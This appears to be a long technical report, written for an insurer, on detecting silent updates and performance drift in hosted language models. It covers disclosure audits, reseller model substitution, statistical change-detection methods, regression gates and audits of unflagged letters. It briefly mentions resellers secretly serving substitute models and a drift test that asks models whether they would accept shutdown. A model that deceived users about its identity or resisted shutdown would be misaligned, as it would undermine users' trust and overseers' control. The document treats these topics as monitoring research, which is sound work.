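Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes changes that affected the company's programming assistant and two related products, one of them a toolkit for building agents, but not the ordinary interface for developers. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the assistant's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses made the program seem frozen. It told users about this change, and its own tests had shown a slight loss of quality. On 26 March,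 it tried to save money for users who came back after more than an hour by deleting the model's older reasoning once. A bug caused the deletion to repeat at every later step, so the assistant kept losing the reasons for what it was doing. On 16 April, Anthropic added a system instruction that limited the length of answers, which made the assistant worse at programming.

User complaints again prompted the investigation, and Anthropic restored the higher effort setting solely because of them. The deletion bug had passed several code reviews and automated tests, and engineers needed more than a week to find it. Only the length limit was found through an evaluation. Weeks of testing before release had found nothing wrong, but Anthropic later removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

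A deployer that used the developer interface with its own instructions would have avoided all the problems of 2026. In 2025, the best-protected deployers were those that happened to use Amazon's cloud, where misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests and the other faults did not occur. The next fault could just as well affect Amazon's cloud and not Anthropic's own service. Both accounts come from Anthropic, and they are not evidence that its service is less stable than those of companies that publish less.

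Complaints helped because programmers notice immediately when an assistant loses the context of its task. The insurer's staff would probably also notice strange drafts, but they would probably miss an urgent letter left unread in the ordinary queue.

### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience and that the provider does not disclose. They scored nine providers on 29 questions about what an outsider can learn from public documents, contract terms and ordinary use of the interface. On average, the providers earned 44% of the possible points. The table gives some of the results.

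| What the provider does | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Puts version numbers or dates in model names | 9 |
| Keeps a public log of changes | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a model name that customers can pin | 5 |
| Lists the snapshot that each alias currently points to | 2 |
| Marks changes that affect safety in its log | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot behind its safety results | 1 |
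| Lets outsiders link the model they use to its published evaluation | 0 |

The logs mostly record new models and prices, and fewer than half of the providers describe changes in how an existing version behaves. The last row of the table does not mean that providers neglect safety testing. OpenAI published a forty-page safety report on GPT-5, but it calls the tested models gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while customers request models by names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Anthropic names the snapshot it tested, but customers have to trust that they are receiving it. The hosting company Replicate labels each version with a code computed from its contents. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that the obstacle is not mainly technical.

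The insurer relies on its own tests, so the missing link to safety reports matters less to it than the gaps in the middle of the table. It mainly needs to know whether the model it uses in June is the same one it tested in March.

One person scored the providers. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. The scores also cover only public information, and a provider may tell a large customer more. A difference of a point or two between providers therefore means little. The complete absence of a public link is a more reliable finding because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples.

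Six of the nine providers also restrict benchmarking or forbid uses that compete with their own products. Providers are unlikely to enforce a clause about competitors against an insurer that tests a model on its own letters. But Cohere, which scored well on disclosure, bans use of its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes", so a customer would be safer getting written permission for its tests.

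### Resellers that supply a different model

Some sellers do not supply the advertised model in the first place. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 in countries where the provider does not sell them. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested eight models on each of three popular ones. To identify each model, they used fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a model other than the one advertised. On two of the services, answers from the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small model with published weights.

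Such a match is strong evidence but not proof. When the researchers tested the method on services they had set up themselves, it reported a substitution 3% of the time when there was none and missed a real one 5% of the time.

Even a model that matches the advertised one can give poor answers. All three resellers appeared to supply the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet through them it answered only about 37% of MedQA medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.8% through Google's own interface. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. Conversely, the apparent substitutes for GPT-5 scored only 2 to 8 points lower than the real model on a mathematics competition, so a buyer who tested them only with that benchmark might have accepted them.

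The audit covered only three services, in late 2025, and excluded the established cloud companies. An insurer that contracts directly with a provider therefore faces little of this risk. It is more exposed if it buys complaint-handling software from a small supplier that gets model access through another company. The insurer can ask the supplier which company's interface the software calls, and have the answer written into the contract.

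## How can a user detect that the model has changed?

None of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall scored lets an outsider confirm which model is answering. The insurer can still compare the model's outputs over time. Short artificial prompts, sent hourly or daily, cost little and can show that something has changed. To find out whether the change matters, the insurer has to rerun letters whose correct answers it already knows.

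### Comparing two samples of outputs

A hosted model's answers vary even when the model has not changed, so comparing one old output with one new output proves little. The insurer needs a sample of outputs from the day of validation and another from today. If P and Q are the distributions of outputs on those two days, the insurer wants to know whether P = Q. A two-sample test calculates how often two samples from a single distribution would differ at least as much as these two do.

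Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this idea to hosted language models. Their most effective test lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token, a word or part of a word. With that count as the measure of similarity, the distance between the samples is:

average similarity within P + average similarity within Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q

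The distance is close to zero if old and new answers resemble each other as much as the old answers resemble one another. The test used 25 prompts that each asked for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage, with about ten answers per prompt. The changes to detect were lower numerical precision in the weights and hidden watermarks in the output. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected a real change in about three out of four attempts.

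In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave outputs that did not match the weights Meta had published. The insurer's provider publishes no weights, so the insurer has to use the outputs it collected on the day of validation as the reference. The test prompts don't have to resemble complaint letters. When the researchers trained a model further on programming examples, its continuations of Wikipedia passages also changed enough for their test to detect.

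### Tracking log-probabilities

Before choosing each token, the model gives every possible token a probability, and some interfaces return the logarithms of the highest ones. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, −0.10 means about 90%, and −2.40 means about 9%. By comparing these values for the same prompt over time, a user can detect shifts too small to change the chosen token, which the answer alone would not show.

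The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* has five steps:

1. Send a prompt of one token, the letter "x", and request one token of output with its log-probabilities.
2. Repeat the request, for example ten times, because the values fluctuate slightly, and average the log-probability of each token.
3. Do the same at a later date.
4. Take the absolute difference between the old and new average for each token, and average these differences over all tokens.
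5. Use a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the result.

Suppose the interface returns two tokens. Their log-probabilities average −0.10 and −2.40 before, and −0.16 and −2.10 after. The statistic is:

(|−0.10 − (−0.16)| + |−2.40 − (−2.10)|) / 2 = (0.06 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.18

Whether 0.18 is large depends on how much the statistic varies when the model has not changed. For the permutation test, a computer pools the ten old and ten new responses, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates the statistic. If only 1% of the random splits give 0.18 or more, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

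To measure accuracy, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small models by training them further, removing weights or adding random noise. The AUC in the table measures how well the statistic separates altered models from unaltered ones. The costs are estimates for hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
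| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the two highest AUCs overlap, so log-probability tracking may not be more accurate than the algebra questions, but it is over 2,000 times cheaper. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of further training. All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and changes the model much less.

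The researchers also ran the method every hour for more than four months on 189 endpoints, each one model at one provider. They did not know when real changes happened, so they chose a strict alarm rule. The statistic had to exceed 1.0 and be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Under this rule, the 0.18 in the example would not have raised an alarm.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, at seven of the ten providers. All but three affected models with published weights, and none occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers had asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The cause of the 37 shifts in output is therefore unconfirmed. The true number could also be higher, because the method compared each day's output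 with the previous day's and could miss a change that a provider phased in slowly. The insurer can avoid this weakness by comparing each day's output with that from the day of validation.

The method's main limit is that many interfaces do not return log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, which connects customers to more than 60 providers, returned them. Access can also get worse. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own interface.

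### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, B3IT, that achieves similar sensitivity using only the output text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the answer. At temperature zero, an ordinary prompt almost always produces the same first token. When a border input is sent repeatedly, tiny differences in the calculation lead the model to return sometimes one token and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, so that it returns the same token every time.

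The user finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. On most of the services tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The user then sends each border input 50 times to record its normal mix of answers. Each later check sends five border inputs three times each. If two answers are equally likely, three requests will give the same answer a quarter of the time by chance, so that result on a single prompt is weak evidence that the model has changed. All five prompts would do this by chance only about once in 1,000 checks.

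On altered versions of nine small models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best rival method that used only text cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. The researchers then searched 131 commercial endpoints and found border inputs on 73% to 78% of them, depending on how thoroughly they searched. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One of these changes matched an entry in Together AI's public log, which recorded that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one.

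B3IT does not work if a model reasons before it answers and the provider hides the reasoning, because the user cannot see the first token. It also works best at temperature zero, which some providers no longer allow. After the model changes, the old border inputs may no longer be close to a tie, and the user may have to search for new ones.

A more expensive method avoids that search by using the same prompts for every model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests per check and compares the answers with those from a baseline date. In trials on the researchers' own server, the monitor detected a new model, new serving software and lower numerical precision at the next hourly check. It needed 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

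Checking more often produces more false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about one a day if run every hour. Leshin and colleagues therefore add up the evidence over successive checks and report a change only when the total passes a fixed level.

### Why an alarm says nothing about harm

In December 2025 the monitor reported a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The outputs had changed measurably, but that alone did not show whether they were worse. In November, nearly every check of one model at another company, DeepInfra, had reported a change, possibly because requests kept going to different machines rather than because the company was constantly updating the model.

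An alarm does not identify the cause of a change. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a reseller with a trusted source of the same model by repeatedly asking both to pick a letter, number or colour from a list. The 250 requests to the reseller cost less than five cents. But a hidden instruction or a different setting can trigger the same alarm as a substitute model.

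The size of a change in a model's outputs is also a poor guide to its effect on a task. Gao and colleagues compared versions of Llama models on programming problems and found that the distance between two models' outputs explained only 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Some pairs had very different outputs but almost equal accuracy, often because both models failed nearly every problem in different ways.

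Conversely, a harmful change may raise no alarm. A new filter that blocked letters mentioning suicide would not affect the model's response to the letter "x", and a rare routing fault would barely change the averages. The insurer should therefore run a proper test as soon as there is an alarm, and from time to time even without an alarm.

### Rerunning the same cases

The proper test uses a regression set, a fixed set of cases that shows what has become worse after a change. Zhou recommends a compact set that covers the most important tasks and includes earlier failures. The insurer reruns the set whenever the model version, the instructions, the method of retrieving documents or the documents themselves change. It then checks the outputs for new errors, such as an unsupported promise in a drafted reply, but doesn't require them to match the old ones word for word.

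The insurer might use 1,000 letters with reference answers, including calm letters about operations and every urgent letter that an earlier version missed. These belong with the development set, because staff will adjust the instructions to fix the failures. The letters cannot give a fair estimate of recall, but they are still useful for comparing two versions.

Suppose the old version gets 950 letters right and the new one 960. Because both versions handled the same letters, the insurer can compare their results letter by letter.

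| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

McNemar's test shows whether the gain could be due to chance. As *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains, it uses only the cases on which the versions differ, here the 40 newly right letters and the 30 newly wrong ones:

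(40 − 30)² / (40 + 30) = 100 / 70 = 1.43

The result would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A split of 44 to 26 would have been enough, but 40 to 30 may well be noise. So the insurer has no good evidence that the new version is better. It should read the 30 letters that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. If most of them are urgent letters that the system now misses, and most of the 40 gains are ordinary letters that it no longer flags as urgent, the update has made the system worse for customers even though its accuracy rose.

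Researchers call these new errors negative flips, and they are common in real updates. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models on judging whether a document is relevant to a search. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1, but it got 5.7% of the cases the older model had judged correctly wrong. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0, the rate was 22.6%. The insurer's rate of 3.2% (30 out of 950) would be lower than both.

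The insurer would save work if it could predict which letters will flip and check only those. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested this approach on small open-weight models. In one flip, Qwen 2.5 correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. The old model's uncertainty explained only part of the flips, and less on harder tasks. No other signal worked best for every task and update. The signals also required internal model data that closed interfaces do not provide, so a customer of a hosted model still has to rerun its cases.

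### A gate for planned upgrades

When a provider announces a new version and the old one is still available, the insurer can test the new one before switching. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a release gate. The deployer writes down what the system must do, groups its test cases by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and sets a threshold for each group. If the new version misses any threshold, the upgrade stops until someone reviews the problem. In the paper's example of a programming assistant, more than 95% of the database code must pass its tests, all structured output must have the right format, and no code may fail a security check.

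The insurer could build its gate from its original pass marks for recall and the number of flagged letters, plus a requirement that every score arrive in the format its software expects. It could also require a person to read every urgent letter that the old version caught and the new one missed.

Chishti and colleagues tested the approach on a small scale. They wrote 25 programming prompts in three groups (authentication, data validation and structured output) and gave them to seven Claude models three to five times each, collecting the answers by hand from the public website. The models' database and authentication code stayed stable across versions, but their structured output varied. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. Either difference could break a program that had worked with another version.

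The trial shows that separate groups can reveal problems that an overall score would hide. The researchers did not measure how often their gate would have blocked a good update or passed a bad one, so the trial is not evidence that a gate leads to better decisions. They chose the thresholds by intuition, and some answers passed in one run and failed in the next. For example, one of Sonnet 4's database functions passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change by the provider, but ordinary variation could also explain the result.

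Random variation matters more as the number of groups grows. If a gate has ten groups and each has a 5% chance of failing by chance, it will block 40% of harmless upgrades. The insurer can limit this by rerunning a failed group before rejecting an upgrade, but it should keep zero tolerance for the few errors that would be unacceptable even once.

If a problem appears after the switch, going back to the old version can cause new errors. In the relevance study, Llama 3.1 got 6.7% of the cases wrong that Llama 3 had got right, and moving back to Llama 3 introduced errors in 21.8% of the cases that Llama 3.1 had got right. If the model changes unannounced, the insurer has no old version to return to and needs a fallback that it has already tested, such as another provider's model or the clerks who used to sort the letters.

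### How large a change could the test have missed?

A test that finds no significant change may have been too small to detect one. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, checks a drift test the way laboratories check a scale, against itself and against known weights, before trusting it. Kaplan asked two small open-weight models questions such as whether they would accept being switched off, and measured the share of acceptable answers. He then fine-tuned the models on medical advice, a known share of which was harmful, and measured how far their answers shifted.

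In a null test, the same model answers all the questions twice. Any difference between the two runs is noise, which was typically about 3 percentage points in one group of questions. The insurer can run the old version twice on its 1,000 letters. If the two runs disagree on 60 letters, most of the 70 differences between the old and new versions are probably ordinary variation. To check whether the comparison can detect a real decline, the insurer could also send a tenth of the letters to a much weaker model.

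Kaplan also calculates the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors. In the insurer's comparison, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √70 / 1,000, or 0.84 percentage points, so the minimum is 2.3 points.

When a test finds no significant change, Kaplan reports how large a change the data don't rule out. This equivalence bound is the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. The insurer measured a gain of 1 point, with an interval from −0.4 to +2.4, so the bound is ±2.4 points. It can report that it found no significant change in accuracy and that the data are consistent with changes of up to 2.4 points, rather than reporting "no change".

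The minimum detectable drift is larger for urgent letters. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 letters are urgent and the versions disagree on 24 of them, half in each direction. The standard error is then √24 / 300, or 1.6 points, and the minimum detectable drift is 4.6 points, which is 23 letters in a month with 500 urgent ones. The test would miss a fall of 3 points, or 15 letters a month, more often than not. Halving the minimum would again take four times as many urgent letters, or 1,200.

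Adding cases helped Kaplan more than a better grader would have. The language model that scored the answers caused only 2% to 16% of the variation in his comparisons, and most of the rest came from the tested models. He did not count different wordings of one question as separate evidence. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the smallest drift he could detect ranged from about 3 to 11 points.

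Kaplan argues that when the same grader scores both versions, its biases cancel out as long as they affect both equally. That condition is doubtful for the insurer's drafted replies, because a grader's error rates can differ between models, as in Fiedler's biology example.

Kaplan caused the drift himself by fine-tuning rather than testing a provider's updates, so his percentages may not carry over to hosted models. Still, one of his results shows that measured drift can depend on whether the model reasons before answering. He compared a model fine-tuned on advice that was 75% harmful with a copy fine-tuned only on correct advice. In one group of questions, their shares of acceptable answers differed by at most 3 percentage points when both models reasoned first. With reasoning switched off, the model trained on harmful advice was 30 points worse. If the insurer runs its regression set with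 reasoning on and later turns reasoning off to save money, the earlier test results no longer apply.

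## How is a fall in performance noticed when correct answers are scarce?

A regression set shows whether a new version of the system still handles old letters, but not how well the system handles this month's letters, because nobody has written reference answers for them. Suppose the improved system flags 1,000 of the 10,000 letters that arrive in a month. Staff read the flagged letters the same day and find that 475 are urgent. Another 25 urgent letters are among the 9,000 in the ordinary queue, but the insurer does not know how many there are or which ones they are. It needs to notice if the number of urgent letters in that queue rises to 50 or 100.

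### What can drift

Let x stand for a letter and y for the correct answer, urgent or not. P(x) describes which letters arrive and how often, P(y) is the share of letters that are urgent, and P(y|x) is the probability that a letter with given content is urgent.

Input drift is a change in P(x). If the insurer starts selling policies to Spanish speakers, it will receive more letters in Spanish. Class frequencies, P(y), change when a cold January doubles the share of urgent letters. Concept drift is a change in P(y|x). If a new rule shortens the deadline for a type of complaint, more of the same letters will be urgent.

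Other writers use different names. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls a change in P(x) virtual drift and a change in P(y|x) real drift. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), covariate shift means P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Label shift means P(y) changes while urgent letters and ordinary letters each look as they did before.

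A change in class frequencies can do harm even if the model works as well as ever. If 1,000 letters a month are urgent instead of 500, a system that still catches 95% of them misses 50 instead of 25. Meanwhile, precision, the share of flagged letters that are urgent, improves from 48% to about 66%.

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a risk score to identify patients likely to die or enter hospital within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores of about 5.5 million veterans a year and compared them with outcomes from 2017 to 2021. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the share who died or entered hospital fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. They estimate that the drift added 18,288 false positives. Most of the change coincided with the pandemic.

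Nineteen of the model's inputs had shifted markedly, but retraining the model without the suspect inputs did not reduce the drift. A fall in the share of veterans who died or entered hospital, from 3.8% to 3.0%, explains much more, because the score still marked a tenth of veterans as high-risk. Even if that group had still included 48% of the patients who died or entered hospital, precision would have fallen to about 14.4%. So the model ranked patients almost as well as before, and the high-risk group contained more false positives mainly because fewer veterans had the outcome.

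### Measuring change in the letters

Input drift is the easiest kind to measure because it requires no correct answers. Banks often use the population stability index, which compares how cases divide into groups at two times:

Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the share of letters in group j at validation, and pⱼ is the share now. According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a common reading is that a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. If Spanish letters rise from 10% to 20% of the total and the rest are in English, the index is:

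(0.20 − 0.10) · ln(0.20 / 0.10) + (0.80 − 0.90) · ln(0.80 / 0.90) = 0.08

The share of Spanish letters has doubled, yet the index is below the usual alarm level. Such an increase among 10,000 letters could not be due to chance, but the cut-offs do not depend on sample size.

With small samples, chance alone can set off the alarm. If the insurer divides letters into ten groups and compares n new letters with a very large reference sample, the index averages about 9/n when nothing has changed, which is 0.18 for 50 letters and 0.045 for 200. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on data with 14 characteristics and no drift, using an alarm level of 0.2. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 29 days with 100 cases, and on fewer than two days with 200. The index becomes infinite if a group appears in only one of the two samples,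 so a single letter in Ukrainian could trigger an alarm. The insurer should merge rare groups and use at least a few hundred letters for each comparison.

The index works only with groups that somebody has defined in advance, but text embeddings don't need them. An embedding model turns each letter into a long list of numbers, and letters with similar meanings get similar lists. The insurer can then compare old and new letters using the maximum mean discrepancy, the same kind of distance that Model Equality Testing applies to a model's outputs. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) explains that a common measure of the similarity between two texts is exp(−d²/σ), where d is the distance between their lists and σ is the median distance over all pairs.

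Such a comparison can reveal a change that no single text would show. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) applies it to batches of requests from people who may be trying to copy a language model, where each request looks ordinary but the batch does not. But comparing many characteristics together can miss a change in just one. In Singh's simulation, the maximum mean discrepancy with standard settings almost never detected that people in the data had become older, even by 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks one characteristic at a time, detected the drift on up to 90% of the affected days. Those data were tables rather than texts, so the results may differ for letters.

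A distance between embeddings also doesn't show what has changed. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with more readable results, which Microsoft uses in office software with hundreds of millions of users. Developers aren't allowed to read users' requests, so a language model inside the protected system describes each request along 21 dimensions, such as its purpose, subject and tone, partly with the help of simple counts. The developers see only these descriptions, and compare their distribution with that of the requests in the test set.

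The insurer could do the same to check whether this month's letters still resemble those in its test set. If 8% are now about electric cars and the test set has none, it knows which letters to add. It should keep using the same version of the labelling model, because a new version might label the same letters differently.

### When letters and performance change separately

Suppose the system is right about 95% of English letters and 80% of Spanish ones. When the share of Spanish letters rises from 10% to 20%, overall accuracy falls from 93.5% to 92%. That is 150 more errors a month, but the stability index stays in the range treated as no substantial change. If typed letters instead rise from 50% to 80% of the post, and the rest are handwritten, the index is 0.42, far above the alarm level. Yet the system will probably make fewer errors, because typed letters are easier to scan.

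The insurer can reduce this problem by tracking each language separately and setting each alarm according to how badly the system handles that language. Concept drift is harder to detect. If a new rule makes 100 more letters a month urgent and the system flags none of them, recall falls from 95% to 79%. The letters and their scores have not changed, so no statistic calculated from them can reveal the fall. The quickest way to detect it is to have somebody in the legal department tell the team about new rules.

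*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulated mental-health application whose precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while monitors on 22 inputs gave no reliable signal. The monitors raised occasional alarms, but they had also done so before the drift. Tracking precision directly worked well when the correct answers arrived immediately, but a week's delay in the answers also delayed the alarm. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, no alarm came during the simulated period.

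There is little evidence on how well any of these methods work in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Only nine of those 78 evaluated it in live use, and 45 offered no formal evaluation. For generative AI, most of the evidence comes from vendors' claims and other non-academic sources.

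### Auditing the letters that the system did not flag

The most direct way to measure performance is to have people read some of the letters. Staff already read every flagged letter, so the insurer knows its precision without extra reading. But precision can rise even when the system misses more urgent letters. If a model change lowered all the scores, the system might flag only 700 letters, 400 of them urgent. Precision would rise from 48% to 57%, while missed urgent letters would rise from 25 to 100.

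The insurer therefore has to sample the letters that the system left in the queue. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends the same for social media companies, which can estimate how many violations their filters miss by checking a random sample of the posts that remain visible.

Missed letters are rare, so random checks find few of them. If staff read 50 random unflagged letters a week, they will find one of the 25 missed letters about every seven weeks. If the number of missed letters doubled, they would find one about every three and a half weeks, and they would need many months to tell the two rates apart. After a year they would have read 2,600 letters and found about seven missed ones. The insurer could then estimate that the system misses 24 urgent letters a month, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10 to 50.

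Complaints can't replace an audit because they reveal only some of the errors. Suppose five of the 25 customers whose urgent letters the system missed write again. If the insurer counts only the urgent letters it knows about, it will calculate a recall of 475 out of 480, or 99%, when the true figure is 475 out of 500, or 95%. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, examined 36 publicly documented AI failures and judged that monitoring had missed 53% of them. The sample is small and excludes failures that nobody noticed.

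Clerks eventually read the ordinary letters too, and could tick a box if a letter should have reached them sooner. This takes little effort, but the information arrives up to two weeks late and depends on busy people remembering to tick the box.

The insurer can find missed letters more often by using the scores to choose which 50 letters staff read. Suppose 1,000 of the unflagged letters score just below the threshold, and 20 of the 25 missed letters are among them. If staff read 25 of these and 25 of the other 8,000 each week, they will find a missed letter about every two weeks instead of every seven.

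The insurer then has to weight the results, because letters near the threshold make up a larger share of the sample than of the queue. In four weeks, staff read 100 of the 1,000 letters near the threshold, so each represents ten letters. They also read 100 of the other 8,000, so each of these represents 80. If they find two missed letters near the threshold and none elsewhere, the estimate is 20 missed letters over the four weeks. One missed letter in the larger group would add 80 to the estimate. The estimate is correct on average, and as precise as one from a random audit of about 94 letters a week.

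Sampling even more heavily near the threshold would be a mistake. With 40 letters from near the threshold and ten from the rest, staff would find about four missed letters every five weeks. But each letter sampled from the larger group would represent 200, so one missed letter found there would change the estimate so much that it would be no more precise than with random sampling. The audit would also rarely pick up a new kind of urgent letter that the model confidently scores as ordinary.

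Pinterest has used weighted sampling every day for over a year to estimate what share of the content people view breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that using a model's risk scores to choose the sample yielded 6 to 11 times as many violations in a sample of the same size. In the paper's simulation, sampling in proportion to the score made the confidence interval 46% narrower, but sampling in proportion to the score's fourth power made it almost three times as wide as that narrower interval.

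Pinterest uses a language model for most of its labelling, which lets it label 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each type of violation and detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in the weekly rate. The insurer could do the same, but because urgent letters are rare, the labelling model's false alarms could greatly inflate the count of missed ones. If it wrongly called 0.3% of the ordinary letters in the queue urgent, it would add 27 false cases to the 25 urgent letters that were really missed. A person should therefore check every letter that the model marks as urgent.

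### Looking every week

Drafted replies are easier to audit because errors are more common. Suppose staff check 50 drafts a week, and 5% normally contain an error. The insurer wants to know if the rate rises to 10%. It could test each week's results separately, but if each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year would be 93%. A stricter weekly test would raise fewer false alarms, but 50 drafts would then rarely be enough to detect a real rise.

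A better method is to add up the evidence from week to week. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, comes from factory quality control. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, traces such methods to work by Page in 1954 and recommends them for monitoring language models in use. The insurer keeps a running total, S, and updates it after each audited draft:

S = max(0, previous S + w)

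The value of w is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the result is at an error rate of 10% than at 5%. This is ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.693, for a draft with an error and ln(0.90/0.95), or −0.054, for a correct draft. The insurer investigates when the total reaches an alarm level, such as 4.

While the error rate is 5%, the total falls by 0.017 per draft on average and keeps returning to zero. At 10%, it rises by an average of 0.0206 per draft. Dividing the alarm threshold of 4 by 0.0206 gives about 194 drafts before an alarm, or four weeks at 50 a week. The actual average is lower, around 160, because the total can't fall below zero. A sudden collapse raises an alarm much faster, since six errors in eight drafts are enough.

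If the error rate stays at 5%, this chart raises a false alarm about once in 3,900 drafts, or every year and a half. With an alarm level of 3, it would detect the doubling after about 110 drafts, but raise a false alarm every six months. These figures assume that errors are independent, but a dozen drafts about the same flood may all repeat one mistake. The insurer should therefore spread its sample across different subjects.

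The chart can also track outputs when there are no correct answers to compare them with. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes CUSUM charts for chest X-ray software from several vendors. The charts adjust for patients' age and sex, and signal when a product starts to report a finding unusually often or rarely. The insurer could chart the share of letters flagged each day and adjust for language. An alarm would show only that something had changed, possibly the weather rather than the model's performance.

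A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. An anytime-valid test instead limits the chance of ever raising one, no matter how often anybody looks. The insurer can build a simple test of this kind by adding up the same values of w but letting the total fall below zero. If the error rate is 5% or lower, the chance that the total ever reaches 3 is at most 5%. This is because the total is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the results are at a 10% error rate than at 5%. A total of 3 corresponds to a ratio of 20. If the true rate is 5%, the ratio has an expected value of 1 at every point, and a positive quantity with this property has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

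This guarantee makes the anytime-valid test slow to detect a fall in performance after a long good period. After 50 good weeks, the test's total would be about −42. If the error rate then doubled, the total would need more than 40 weeks to climb to 3. The CUSUM chart avoids this delay because good results cannot push its total below zero. The insurer could restart the anytime-valid test every quarter, but each restart would bring a new chance of a false alarm.

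*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a more general test that doesn't require the insurer to name a specific bad error rate. The test calculates a lower limit for the average error rate since launch, which holds at all times at once with a chosen probability. It raises an alarm when this limit exceeds the upper limit of the error rate at validation by more than a margin the user considers tolerable, so harmless drift seldom triggers it.

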